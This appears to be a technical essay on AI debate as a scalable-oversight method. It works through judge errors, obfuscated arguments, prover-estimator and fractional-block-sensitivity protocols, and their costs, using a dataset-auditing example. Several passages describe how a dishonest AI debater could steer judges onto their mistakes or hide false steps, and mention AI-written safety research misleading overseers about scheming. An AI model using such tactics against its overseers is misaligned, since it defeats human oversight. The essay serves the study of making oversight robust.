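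Such errors do much more damage in a debate than in a random sample. Suppose a more careful reading would reverse the judge's verdict on a fixed 1 percent of the conversations, or about 10,500. A random draw hits one of them 1 percent of the time. But if Bob knows which ones they are, he can lead every debate to one of them and defeat an honest Alice. A dishonest Alice can put her false labels on them, where no challenge will succeed. A judge who is right on 99 percent of the conversations could therefore be wrong in every debate. Alice could protect herself by predicting the judge's mistakes and copying them into her labels, but then her total would contain those mistakes.

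*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that tolerates a limited number of systematic judge errors in unknown places. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most that fraction of questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters are all-powerful, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

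Letting Bob make up answers guards against the judge's errors because the conversations the judge gets wrong are one of the sets Bob could choose to correct. If Alice can win whatever Bob marks, she can also win when he marks exactly those conversations, so her claim must be true.

In the running example, suppose Alice claims only that at most 26,214 conversations are harmful. If the true number is 20,972, Bob would have to turn 5,243 harmless conversations into harmful ones to refute her. He can't do that if ε is below half a percent, which is the margin between the true share and her ceiling. If the true share were 2.49 percent, he would need to turn only about 105, so the protocol would reject her true claim unless ε were below about a hundredth of a percent. If Alice claimed an exact number, a single changed verdict would defeat her, so a claim needs some slack to survive. Li and colleagues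 likewise advise being suspicious of any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and could be overturned by changing a single piece of evidence.

The choice of μ matters a great deal. It could describe the questions people normally answer or the questions trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warns that these may be very different, since debaters could steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet in ordinary life and often get wrong. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer them correctly.

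If there are endlessly many possible questions, Bob's marking rule could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests asking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, about each question, and resetting Cliff's memory every time so that he can't adapt his answers to the debate. Asking Cliff about random questions from μ shows whether he marks too many. This takes more calls to the model but no human judgement. However, Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving does not know how to avoid that. For the company's dataset, Bob can simply publish a list of the conversations he marks, and a computer can count them before Alice states her figures.

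In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with. Dai also doubted that many claims would survive. He imagined a debate over whether a computer program ever stops, with an oracle that answers such questions for every program. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all the answers, so Bob could mark all of them, leaving Alice with nothing to rely on.

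Irving replied that there are roughly two options. The first is to use more resources, such as larger teams, more expertise and more time, which sometimes gives more accurate answers. Comparing these with people's usual answers gives some information about ε if μ is known, but μ is hard to determine. The second is to raise ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate, but people's real error rate could still be higher.

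The first option is fairly realistic for estimating a share of conversations. A panel of experts could spend an hour on each of 598 random conversations that the judge had read in a minute each. If they agreed with her every time, the company could be 95 percent confident that her verdicts differ from theirs on less than half a percent of the dataset. But the comparison would miss any error that the experts share with the judge. Dai's example about computer programs is less worrying here, because the harmful share depends on all the conversations equally. If μ weights them equally too, Bob can't remove everything relevant by marking a small fraction.

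Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes may be mostly random. Manipulation, such as flattery, produces errors in a predictable direction. Fatigue gives the company another reason to care about the number of item judgements, since someone who has been reading conversations for five hours is probably less reliable than someone who has been reading for one hour.

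### Wrong verdicts in training

If the company uses debate to train a model, a wrong verdict can also have effects beyond the debate it decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from her verdicts. The paper counts how often they propose a wrong answer before they have learned enough. It doesn't cover how many human labels would be enough to train a model that stands in for the judge.

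Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can guarantee when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, then on some problems any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised method makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a possibly wrong label after every guess, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that matters less as k grows. A single wrong verdict can therefore cause many more mistakes in debate than a wrong label does in online learning, and the difference grows with the difficulty of the problem.

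In one simple problem from the paper, cooperating debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the training lasts. If an average of k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can be at least 1.5k, whatever the debaters do. These are worst cases in which the errors fall in unfavourable places, and real training may go better. Still, they suggest that a small error rate among judges doesn't guarantee a small error rate in the model.

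### Errors that judges share

The calculation with nine judges assumed that they err independently. Suppose instead that all of them misread the same 5 percent of conversations, perhaps because they don't know that a certain phrase is slang for a drug, and that they err independently about 5.3 percent of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 90 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 95 percent of the time instead of 99.9 percent, even with nine hundred judges.

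Shared errors also make random samples less informative. If any two verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n verdicts is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 2,600 verdicts and a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to 96. The correlation could arise because all the judges had the same training and are a little too strict or too lenient as a group. The judge would then believe that she could tell 2 percent from 3 percent, although the real uncertainty in her estimate would be larger than the difference between them. More verdicts would hardly help, since the formula never rises above 1/ρ, or 100.

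*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same mistake on a larger scale, in AI systems that carry out safety research on their successors. Suppose such a system writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. All ten papers may rest on the same assumption about how AI systems work, which would make the risk much higher than it seems. If each paper had an independent 20 percent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, that chance is about one in ten.

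Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the weights and training data that AI systems share, the biases that human reviewers share, and the methods and assumptions that the research shares. Some correlations are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them are correlated on their own. Training makes the problem worse, because a system that learns from human approval tends to keep the errors that reviewers don't notice.

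According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. This matters less for a count over a fixed dataset, because the number of harmful conversations is the sum of the labels even if their errors are correlated, and a halving debate checks that sum. The correlations still affect how far the verdicts behind the sum can be trusted. With the ten papers, they affect the conclusion itself, because no fixed rule such as addition combines ten probabilities into one. Alice and Bob would have to debate how the papers depend on each other as well as whether each is right.

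Letting an AI system pick a few key papers might avoid this, since fewer papers have fewer connections. Bowkis and colleagues object that people would then have to trust the system's judgement about which papers matter most. They think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, such as Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

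## When neither debater can find the false part

A halving debate needs both a reliable judge and a Bob who can tell at every step which half's count is false. So far he has known the true count for every set that came up. If he knows only that Alice's total is wrong, he may lead the judge to a conversation that Alice labelled correctly, and then even a perfect judge will decide in Alice's favour. Researchers ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions.

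### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong answer by any means, and a judge who knew less physics than either had to say who was right. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

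The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes for each debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not a slight one that only statistics would reveal. Their early debates, in free text, did not work reliably even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of the argument. The team therefore made the debates recursive:

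1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other side concedes or contests each objection.
3. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
4. When nobody contests an objection any more, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round, and this verdict settles the whole debate.

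In a sample debate, the dishonest side claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. Two rounds later, the dispute has narrowed to the claim that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, but then the dishonest side has probably counted 5 twice. To stop a debater from choosing whichever meaning is convenient, Barnes and colleagues let the opponent question a copy of that debater from an earlier point in the debate, which hasn't seen the later arguments. They call this cross-examination. It has the same purpose as the hash tree that fixes Alice's counts in advance.

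These rules did not help with a question about two pipes that squirt water. Beth Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe and so a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not find the wrong step to contest.

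### Arguments too large to search

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument has many steps, only a few of which are flawed. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Alice can still claim that the number has no factors, by choosing some number X and arguing that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which one, at this step and every later step, he could factor the number.

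Alice can build such arguments on purpose. Suppose she wants to defend a false statement F in formal logic. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". The second claim counts as true whenever A is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which. She then defends each claim in the same way with another even-chance statement, which gives her four claims, one of them false. After 20 rounds she has about a million claims, and only one is false.

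Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to cause trouble, because Bob could probably convince the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments worried them more. For every physics question they studied, they could construct an obfuscated argument that they could not tell apart from an honest one. An honest argument can also be long, and a single mistake can invalidate it. In both cases, one debater tells the judge that the argument is probably sound, and the other says that it probably contains a flaw somewhere. All or almost all of the steps she checks are correct.

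Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters would find a flaw by following a random path down through its steps. This is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion stays true unless many steps are wrong. For any other argument, the debaters would have to check so many steps that they could write out the whole argument and run a checker over it instead.

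### The same problem in a count

Whether a claim about a mean is robust depends on how wrong it is. Alice's claim of 2 percent requires about 10,485 false labels, while a claim that is off by one conversation requires only one.

Suppose Bob's model cannot tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, and he has only a random sample of 2,600 conversations with human verdicts. About 78 of these are harmful, while Alice's figure of 2 percent implies 52, so he knows her total is wrong. But each time the debate halves the disputed set, it also halves the part of his sample that lies in it. After five steps, only about 81 sampled conversations are left. He expects 2.4 harmful ones among them if the true share there is 3 percent, and 1.6 if Alice's 2 percent is right. He can't distinguish these, and 15 steps remain. He could collect new human verdicts at every step, but the debate was supposed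 to avoid the need for them.

If Bob instead tosses a coin at every step, the debate ends at a random conversation and catches Alice only about 1 percent of the time. The company would need about 299 such debates to catch her 95 percent of the time, and these would take as many item judgements as checking her labels at random without Bob.

Bob does better if he can count small sets exactly. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can do this up to a certain size but can only roughly estimate larger sets, except for a few whose exact count they happen to know. Even if both debaters know the true count for one of these large sets, Alice can still claim k more. She estimates the count for each half of the set, then adds half of the shortfall from her claim to each estimate. Bob has the same rough estimates, so he can't tell which half is worse. Each step spreads her excess over twice as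 many sets, until the excess in each is too small to distinguish from the error in the estimates.

For example, suppose Alice's total is off by 1,000 conversations and both debaters can count batches of 128. Reaching one of the 8,192 batches takes 13 halvings. If Alice's estimates are good, she has to be wrong in only about one batch in eight, so a Bob who chooses at random will usually reach a batch where her count is right. Each random halving discards half of the remaining errors on average, so ten halvings leave about one error, and the last three usually discard that one too.

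With 10,485 false labels spread evenly, about 72 percent of the batches would contain at least one. Bob could pick a batch at random, check all 128 conversations himself and show the judge a false label. Obfuscation therefore does little to hide a large error in the count, but a random sample would also detect an error that large. Obfuscation does the most harm when the error is small, which is where a halving debate had its greatest advantage over sampling.

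### Making Alice find the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob, called the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice, called the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong.

Alice first answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes. Software draws a random yes or no with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

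1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of them. It may depend on the answers to the earlier ones, so he can say, for instance, that part 2 must be false if part 1 is true.
4. Software draws an answer for each part from Bob's probabilities and computes what these answers imply for the current claim.
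5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

After the last round, the judge answers the one small question that remains.

Let s be +1 if Alice says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "about right". Number the rounds from d down to 1, and let r be a fixed number between 0 and 1. Alice's payoffs are

- r^(d+1) at the start, if the random answer matches hers,
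- r^k · s · (M − p_k) in round k, where p_k is Bob's probability for the current claim and M is 1 if the answers drawn for the parts make it true and 0 if they don't,
- s · (O − p₀) at the end, where O is the judge's verdict and p₀ is Bob's probability for the last claim.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 90 percent, but his figures for its parts imply only 60 percent. On average, Alice gains 0.3 · r^k if she said "too high" and loses the same amount if she said "too low".

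Under these rules, Alice gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument. Suppose one of q parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a probability of 1/q of being false. Alice can only guess, so she will most likely pick a true part, for which Bob's figure is off by 1/q. If she picks a true part again in the next round, his figure will be off by only 1/q². By the time the judge confirms that the last claim is true, Bob has already said that it is almost certainly true.

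### When small errors add up

The new rules are harder on an honest Alice, because Bob can express a little doubt about every part of a true argument. Whether this hurts her depends on how errors in the parts affect the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in their original theorem, and the corrected proof relies on a condition called ρ-stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, for any small probability ε, whenever Bob's probability for each part is off by at most ε, the probability he implies for the whole is off by at most ρε. The smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, a measure mathematicians already used for yes-or-no functions.

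The next table shows one step for each of two claims, both split into four equal parts. The first claim is about the share of conversations that are harmful. The theorem covers only yes-or-no claims, but a share can be put in that form if Bob gives, for each part, the probability that a randomly drawn conversation is harmful. The second claim is that Alice's counts for all four parts are right.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Whole |
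|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful share | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Bob's estimate of it | 2% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| True chance that Alice's count is right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bob's estimate of it | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

For the harmful share, Bob's errors on the four parts are 1, 1, 0 and 2 percentage points. The error for the whole is their average, 1 point, and an average can't exceed its largest value. So ρ is 1, however many parts there are.

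Bob says that exactly one of the four counts is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is off by only 25 percentage points on each count, but by 100 points on the whole claim, because he implies that it is certainly false. Here ρ is 4, and with q parts it is q. With 1,024 batches, a 0.1% doubt about each is enough to deny the whole claim.

Alice makes an "all parts are true" claim in a halving debate, even though the debate is about a mean. She states an exact count for each half, and both counts have to be right, so ρ is 2 at every step.

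The growing payoffs compensate an honest Alice for this. Suppose Bob's probability for the current claim is off by e, and his worst error among the parts is e′. The parts then imply a figure for the whole that is off by at most ρe′, so Alice gains at least

r^k · (e − ρe′)

on average by naming the direction of his error correctly. She then moves on to the worst part, where the same rule gives her r^(k−1) · e′ before any new deduction. If r = 1/ρ, this is exactly the r^k · ρe′ that Bob had saved in the round before. He can put off the loss but not avoid it, because the judge's own verdict comes at the end. Over the whole debate Alice gains at least r^d · e, whereas Bob's false opening estimate saved him only r^(d+1) · e. So if ρ is greater than 1, the lie costs him more than he gains from it.

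### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice must also be able to answer every question that her own argument raises, which in the running example means every count and every label. Suppose that, for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions, she can do this, and that the splits are ρ-stable for at least the same fraction. For a debate with d rounds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove two things:

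- On at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any fixed strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is how often her answers are right and η can be as small as the designers like.

If Alice is right 90 percent of the time, she therefore receives at most about nine tenths of the payoff for honest play. The second guarantee holds even if her arguments are unstable or nobody can answer their sub-questions, so she still does not gain from a false claim, although she may lose with a true one. Developers can also use her average payoff to test whether training has worked. If it stays below the level for honest play, she is giving wrong answers, her arguments are too fragile, or she cannot answer her own sub-questions.

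Bob's effort is of the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. This is the size of a circuit that may consult Alice's model at every gate. The factor 2^(3q) rules out wide splits. It is 64 for halves and 4,096 for quarters, but for 32 parts it is already about 10²⁹. The number of rounds seems to matter less, since it appears only as d². But η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or the allowance would swamp the reward for honesty.

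For exact counts, meeting this requirement would take Bob far more work than labelling all 1,048,576 conversations. With ρ = 2 and 20 rounds, an honest Alice earns about one two-millionth, and 1/η² alone exceeds 4 trillion.

If Bob estimates shares instead, ρ is 1 and the rewards barely need to grow. At exactly 1, a false opening estimate would neither help nor hurt him, so the designers would choose a slightly higher value. With 1.1, an honest Alice would earn at least 1/1.1²¹, or about 0.14. This assumes that the proof for yes-or-no claims also holds for shares, as its arithmetic suggests. Even then, a company whose decision depends on a hundredth of a percentage point would need estimates that precise.

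Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a way to make an unstable argument stable. Alice replaces each small question with a vote over several independent pieces of evidence, so that doubt about any one piece changes little. But with this method, safety also depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. If all the pieces share a flaw, the vote may confirm a false claim.

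The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about this company and this dataset. Bob's worst estimates could all concern the audit that matters most. The later protocol of Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each question separately.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof that a good Bob exists holds Alice's strategy fixed and starts Bob with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof corrects them, until she can no longer exploit any difference. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps Bob's circuit fairly small. But nobody could carry out this construction, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. Developers would have to train Bob instead and hope that he learns a similar strategy. Because he has to adapt to Alice,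 Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update of hers.

### A first attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game and presented the results at an AAAI symposium. They took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate opened with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice and Bob started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks of the last claim.

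Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. They trained Bob to minimise his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (0 or 1), rather than on the protocol's payoffs. They trained Alice by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from her original behaviour.

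Neither model improved reliably. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and his Brier score fluctuated almost as much as in a comparison run without training. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 iterations. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's smaller claims were barely related to the larger ones they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though he could read the passage.

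Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. The rules may reward honest play at equilibrium, but training by small adjustments may never reach it. They describe a vicious circle in which incoherent claims make the judge's answers noisy, the noise keeps Bob from learning to estimate, and Bob's guesses give Alice no useful signal about what to change.

The mismatch is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not a result of the small scale, but they list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any direct training in splitting claims among their limitations. Alice barely changed during training, so the experiment did not test where the incentives lead. It also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it does not show whether the protocol can handle them.

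Guan and Hou suggest starting with claims that software can check, then training Bob alone until his estimates are good, and only then letting the two models compete. A count over a labelled dataset would suit this plan well. Software can divide the records, so Alice cannot make smaller claims that are irrelevant, and the labels give the exact count for every part.

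## Debate that forbids fragile claims

In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to find the errors because Bob often cannot. Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol doesn't require either debater to find them. Instead, Bob picks a part of Alice's argument at random, and Alice loses immediately if a random pick would be too unlikely to hit an error.

### Two claims about a majority

Take again the social-science agent whose modelling assumption needs the support of a majority of the published papers. If Alice claims two thirds of them when there is no majority, at least a sixth of all the papers are on her list of supporting papers by mistake. A paper that Bob draws at random from that list is then a false entry with probability at least

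(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob can do this without an opinion about any of the papers. With 11 draws, the chance that he misses every false entry is at most (3/4)¹¹, or about 4 percent. He can ignore the papers that Alice lists as not supporting the assumption, since an error there could only make the majority larger.

If she claims 50 out of 99, one false entry is enough to remove the majority, and Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with a random draw. His chance of finding a false entry rises gradually with the length of the list. A list of 60 papers must contain at least 11 false entries before the majority disappears, which gives him an 18 percent chance per draw. For a list of 55 papers, the chance is 11 percent.

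### Measuring how thinly errors can spread

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule for combining answers. Suppose Alice splits a claim into q parts and answers each with 1 for true or 0 for false. Let z be her list of answers and f the rule that combines them, such as a majority vote. A set B of parts is a *sensitive block* if reversing her answers to exactly those parts changes the value of f. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the solution of a linear program, which gives each sensitive block a weight w_B:

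maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,

subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every B, and, for every part i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i.

Dividing the weights by their total ρ turns them into probabilities. The best way to hide errors from a random check is to draw a sensitive block with these probabilities and make every answer in it false. The combined result is then always wrong, yet each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ.

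Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual gives each part a weight tᵢ:

minimise Σ tᵢ over all parts i,

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the parts in each sensitive block B.

Bob gets his sampling probabilities from this program by setting pᵢ = tᵢ / Σ tⱼ. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing weight onto the blocks and the second as spreading weight over the parts so that it hits every block. Both programs have the same optimal value, so 1/ρ is the most Bob can achieve against the best hiding place unless he knows more about the parts.

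In a large majority vote where two thirds of the q answers are 1, every sensitive block contains at least q/6 of the answers that are 1. If Bob gives each of these 2q/3 answers a weight of 6/q and the others zero, every block has a weight of at least 1 and the total is 4. In the first program, spreading a total weight of 4 evenly over all blocks made up of q/6 of these answers puts a load of exactly 1 on each such answer. Neither side can improve on 4, so ρ = 4, which matches Bob's one-in-four chance.

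For a claim that all n parts are true, each part is a sensitive block by itself, so every tᵢ must be at least 1 and ρ = n. If Alice denies such a claim by pointing to one false part, Bob can put all his weight on that part, and ρ = 1. The original form of debate is best at handling claims like this denial, which a single example can settle.

The measure comes from research on how many input bits an algorithm has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits it to Tal (2013) and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016). The measure also limits how fast errors grow in prover-estimator debate, so both protocols can handle the same class of problems.

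### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining answers, the number of levels d and a limit ρ. Alice then answers the main question with yes or no. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q smaller claims and answers each of them. If her answers do not combine to what she has just claimed, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the solution is above the limit ρ, she loses.
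3. Otherwise Bob picks part i with probability pᵢ, and Alice's answer to it becomes the next claim.

At the end, the judge settles the one small claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the verdict. People must also be able to see that each split makes sense, for instance that a majority of sound papers would justify the assumption. A debater who proposes a split that fails this test loses.

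An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can find splits within the limit and answer every part correctly. So if the judge is reliable, a single loss shows that she gave a wrong answer or made an argument that was too fragile.

Bob only has to understand how the parts combine. A short script could play his role by solving a linear program and drawing a random number. If Bob knows where the error is, he can pick that part and win immediately, so the random draw gives the least he can achieve. The linear program can be hard to solve for complicated rules, because q parts have 2^q − 1 possible blocks, but symmetry gives the solution directly for votes and counts.

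Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice (a dominant strategy, in game theory), and it works for each question separately. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though their paper is purely theoretical.

### How often Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice's current claim is false and her answers have passed both checks. Let B be the set of parts she answered wrongly. Correcting her answers on B would change the combined result from what she claimed to the true value, so B must be a sensitive block.

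The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while the weights of all the parts add up to at most ρ. So

P(Bob picks a wrong answer) = Σ tᵢ over B / Σ tⱼ over all parts ≥ 1/ρ.

If Bob picks a wrong answer, the next claim is also false, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the claim that reaches the judge is false with probability at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

Repeating the debate with fresh random draws makes a false claim more likely to be caught. The chance that R debates all fail to catch it is at most (1 − ρ^(−d))^R, so about 3ρ^d debates are enough to catch a false claim 95 percent of the time. With ρ = 4, this means 11 debates for one level, 47 for two and 191 for three. A tree with three levels and 99 parts at each split has 970,299 final claims, so making 191 judgements is far less work than checking every claim. But each extra level requires about four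 times as many debates.

### Why no other protocol does much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker and give this checker every advantage. The checker sees Alice's whole tree of claims from the start, can discuss it with her at any length, and chooses each question to the oracle after seeing the earlier answers. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who errs with probability at most ε still needs at least

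(1 − 2ε) ρ^d

queries. For an error rate of 5 percent, this is 0.9ρ^d. In the example of 50 papers out of 99, the checker has to examine at least 45.

To see why, suppose Alice is right and the checker asks m questions. The first linear program, applied to the whole tree, gives a way to draw a sensitive block of final answers at random so that each answer is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ^d. The checker's questions therefore hit the random block with probability at most m/ρ^d, so there is some particular block that they hit with at most that probability. If the human verdicts on exactly this block were reversed, Alice's main claim would be false, but the checker would notice no difference unless it asked about the block. To give the right answer in both cases, the checker needs m to be nearly as large as ρ^d.

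This proof requires the final questions in the tree to differ from one another. If an "all true" claim consisted of 99 copies of the same question, one answer would settle the whole claim.

The bound is consistent with the halving debate, where the judge reads a single conversation, because it counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. Bob can steer a halving debate reliably only if he has a label for every conversation, and in the theory he can get these labels only by asking the oracle. A company would instead give him a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, and the bound does not cover what he could learn from it.

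Li and colleagues think better protocols will have to drop the assumption of a pure oracle. Some classical proof systems do this for ordinary computations by using the program's code, but we have no readable code for human judgement. They suggest that a protocol might benefit from Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Accurate predictions of human verdicts seem a natural place to start, at least for labelling records.

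### The company's claim in one step

The definition also gives figures for the company's 1,048,576 conversations. The calculations below are derived from it and do not appear in the paper.

Suppose Alice claims that at most 2.5 percent of the conversations are harmful, and supports this by labelling every conversation. She labels 20,972 of them, or 2 percent, as harmful and the other 1,027,604 as harmless. For the total to exceed the limit of 26,214, at least 5,243 of the labels that say "harmless" must be false. So

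ρ = 1,027,604 / 5,243 ≈ 0.98 / 0.005 = 196.

Bob draws from the conversations that Alice calls harmless, and needs 586 draws to catch a false claim 95 percent of the time. This is almost the same as the random check of stated labels, which took 598 draws for the same margin. Bob needs slightly fewer draws because he skips the conversations that Alice admits are harmful.

The cost depends mainly on how far her labelled share lies below the limit:

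| Share that Alice labels harmful | False labels needed to overturn her claim | ρ | Item judgements for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,729 | 66 | 197 |
| 2% | 5,243 | 196 | 586 |
| 2.4% | 1,049 | 976 | about 2,900 |
| 2.49% | 105 | 9,738 | about 29,000 |
| 2.5% (26,214 conversations) | 1 | 1,022,362 | about 971,000 |

The last figure is based on Bob never drawing the same conversation twice. Each tenfold reduction in the margin increases the work required about tenfold.

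The opposite claim is much easier to check. Suppose Alice says that *more* than 2.5 percent are harmful and labels 3 percent, or 31,457 conversations, as harmful. Her claim fails only if at least 5,243 of these labels are false, so ρ is 31,457 / 5,243, or about 6, and 17 draws are enough. The margin is half a percentage point in both cases, but here all the errors that could overturn her claim are among the conversations she labeled harmful, so Bob can concentrate on those.

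A uniform sample would not have this advantage. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) use a related condition for protocols with only one AI system. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The number of human answers needed by the protocol in the second paper grows like 1/ε. With a margin of half a percentage point, 1/ε is about 200 for both claims. The weights from the linear program reduce this only to 196 for the claim that few conversations are harmful, but to 6 for the claim that many are.

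### What extra levels cost

An exact count defended by halving is an "all true" claim with two parts at every step, so ρ = 2. After 20 levels, Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a false count is

2^(−20) = 1 / 1,048,576.

To reach 95 percent, the company would have to hold about 3.1 million debates, three times as many as there are conversations.

The guarantee is so weak because this framework classifies each part only as true or false, regardless of how wrong it is. If Alice's total is off by one, there may be only one false half at each level and one false label at the end, and Bob will almost never reach that label by guessing. If her total is off by 10,485, at least that many labels are false, and Bob catches her about 1 percent of the time by guessing. Both totals count as false, so the guarantee has to cover the harder case, where the total is off by one.

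A claim with slack loses most of that slack in the same way when Alice splits it twice. Suppose she divides the conversations into 1,024 batches of 1,024 and gives each batch a ceiling two above the number of conversations she labels harmful there. If three batches broke their ceilings and turned out to be entirely harmful, the total would still be within the company's limit, but with four it might not be. Overturning the main claim therefore takes four bad batches, and ρ is 1,024 / 4 = 256. Within a batch, three false labels out of roughly 1,000 are enough to break the ceiling, so ρ is about 334. The product of the two is about 86,000, compared with 196 when Alice makes the same claim in one step.

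The two levels make contradictory assumptions about a bad batch, which might consist entirely of harmful conversations at the upper level but exceed its ceiling by only one at the lower level. As a result, 12 false labels, three in each of four batches, overturn Alice's argument even though the total is far below the limit.

| Claim and how Alice splits it | ρ at each level | Fewest false labels that overturn the argument | Guaranteed chance per debate |
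|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count, 20 halvings | 2 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Exact count, two levels of 1,024 parts | 1,024 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
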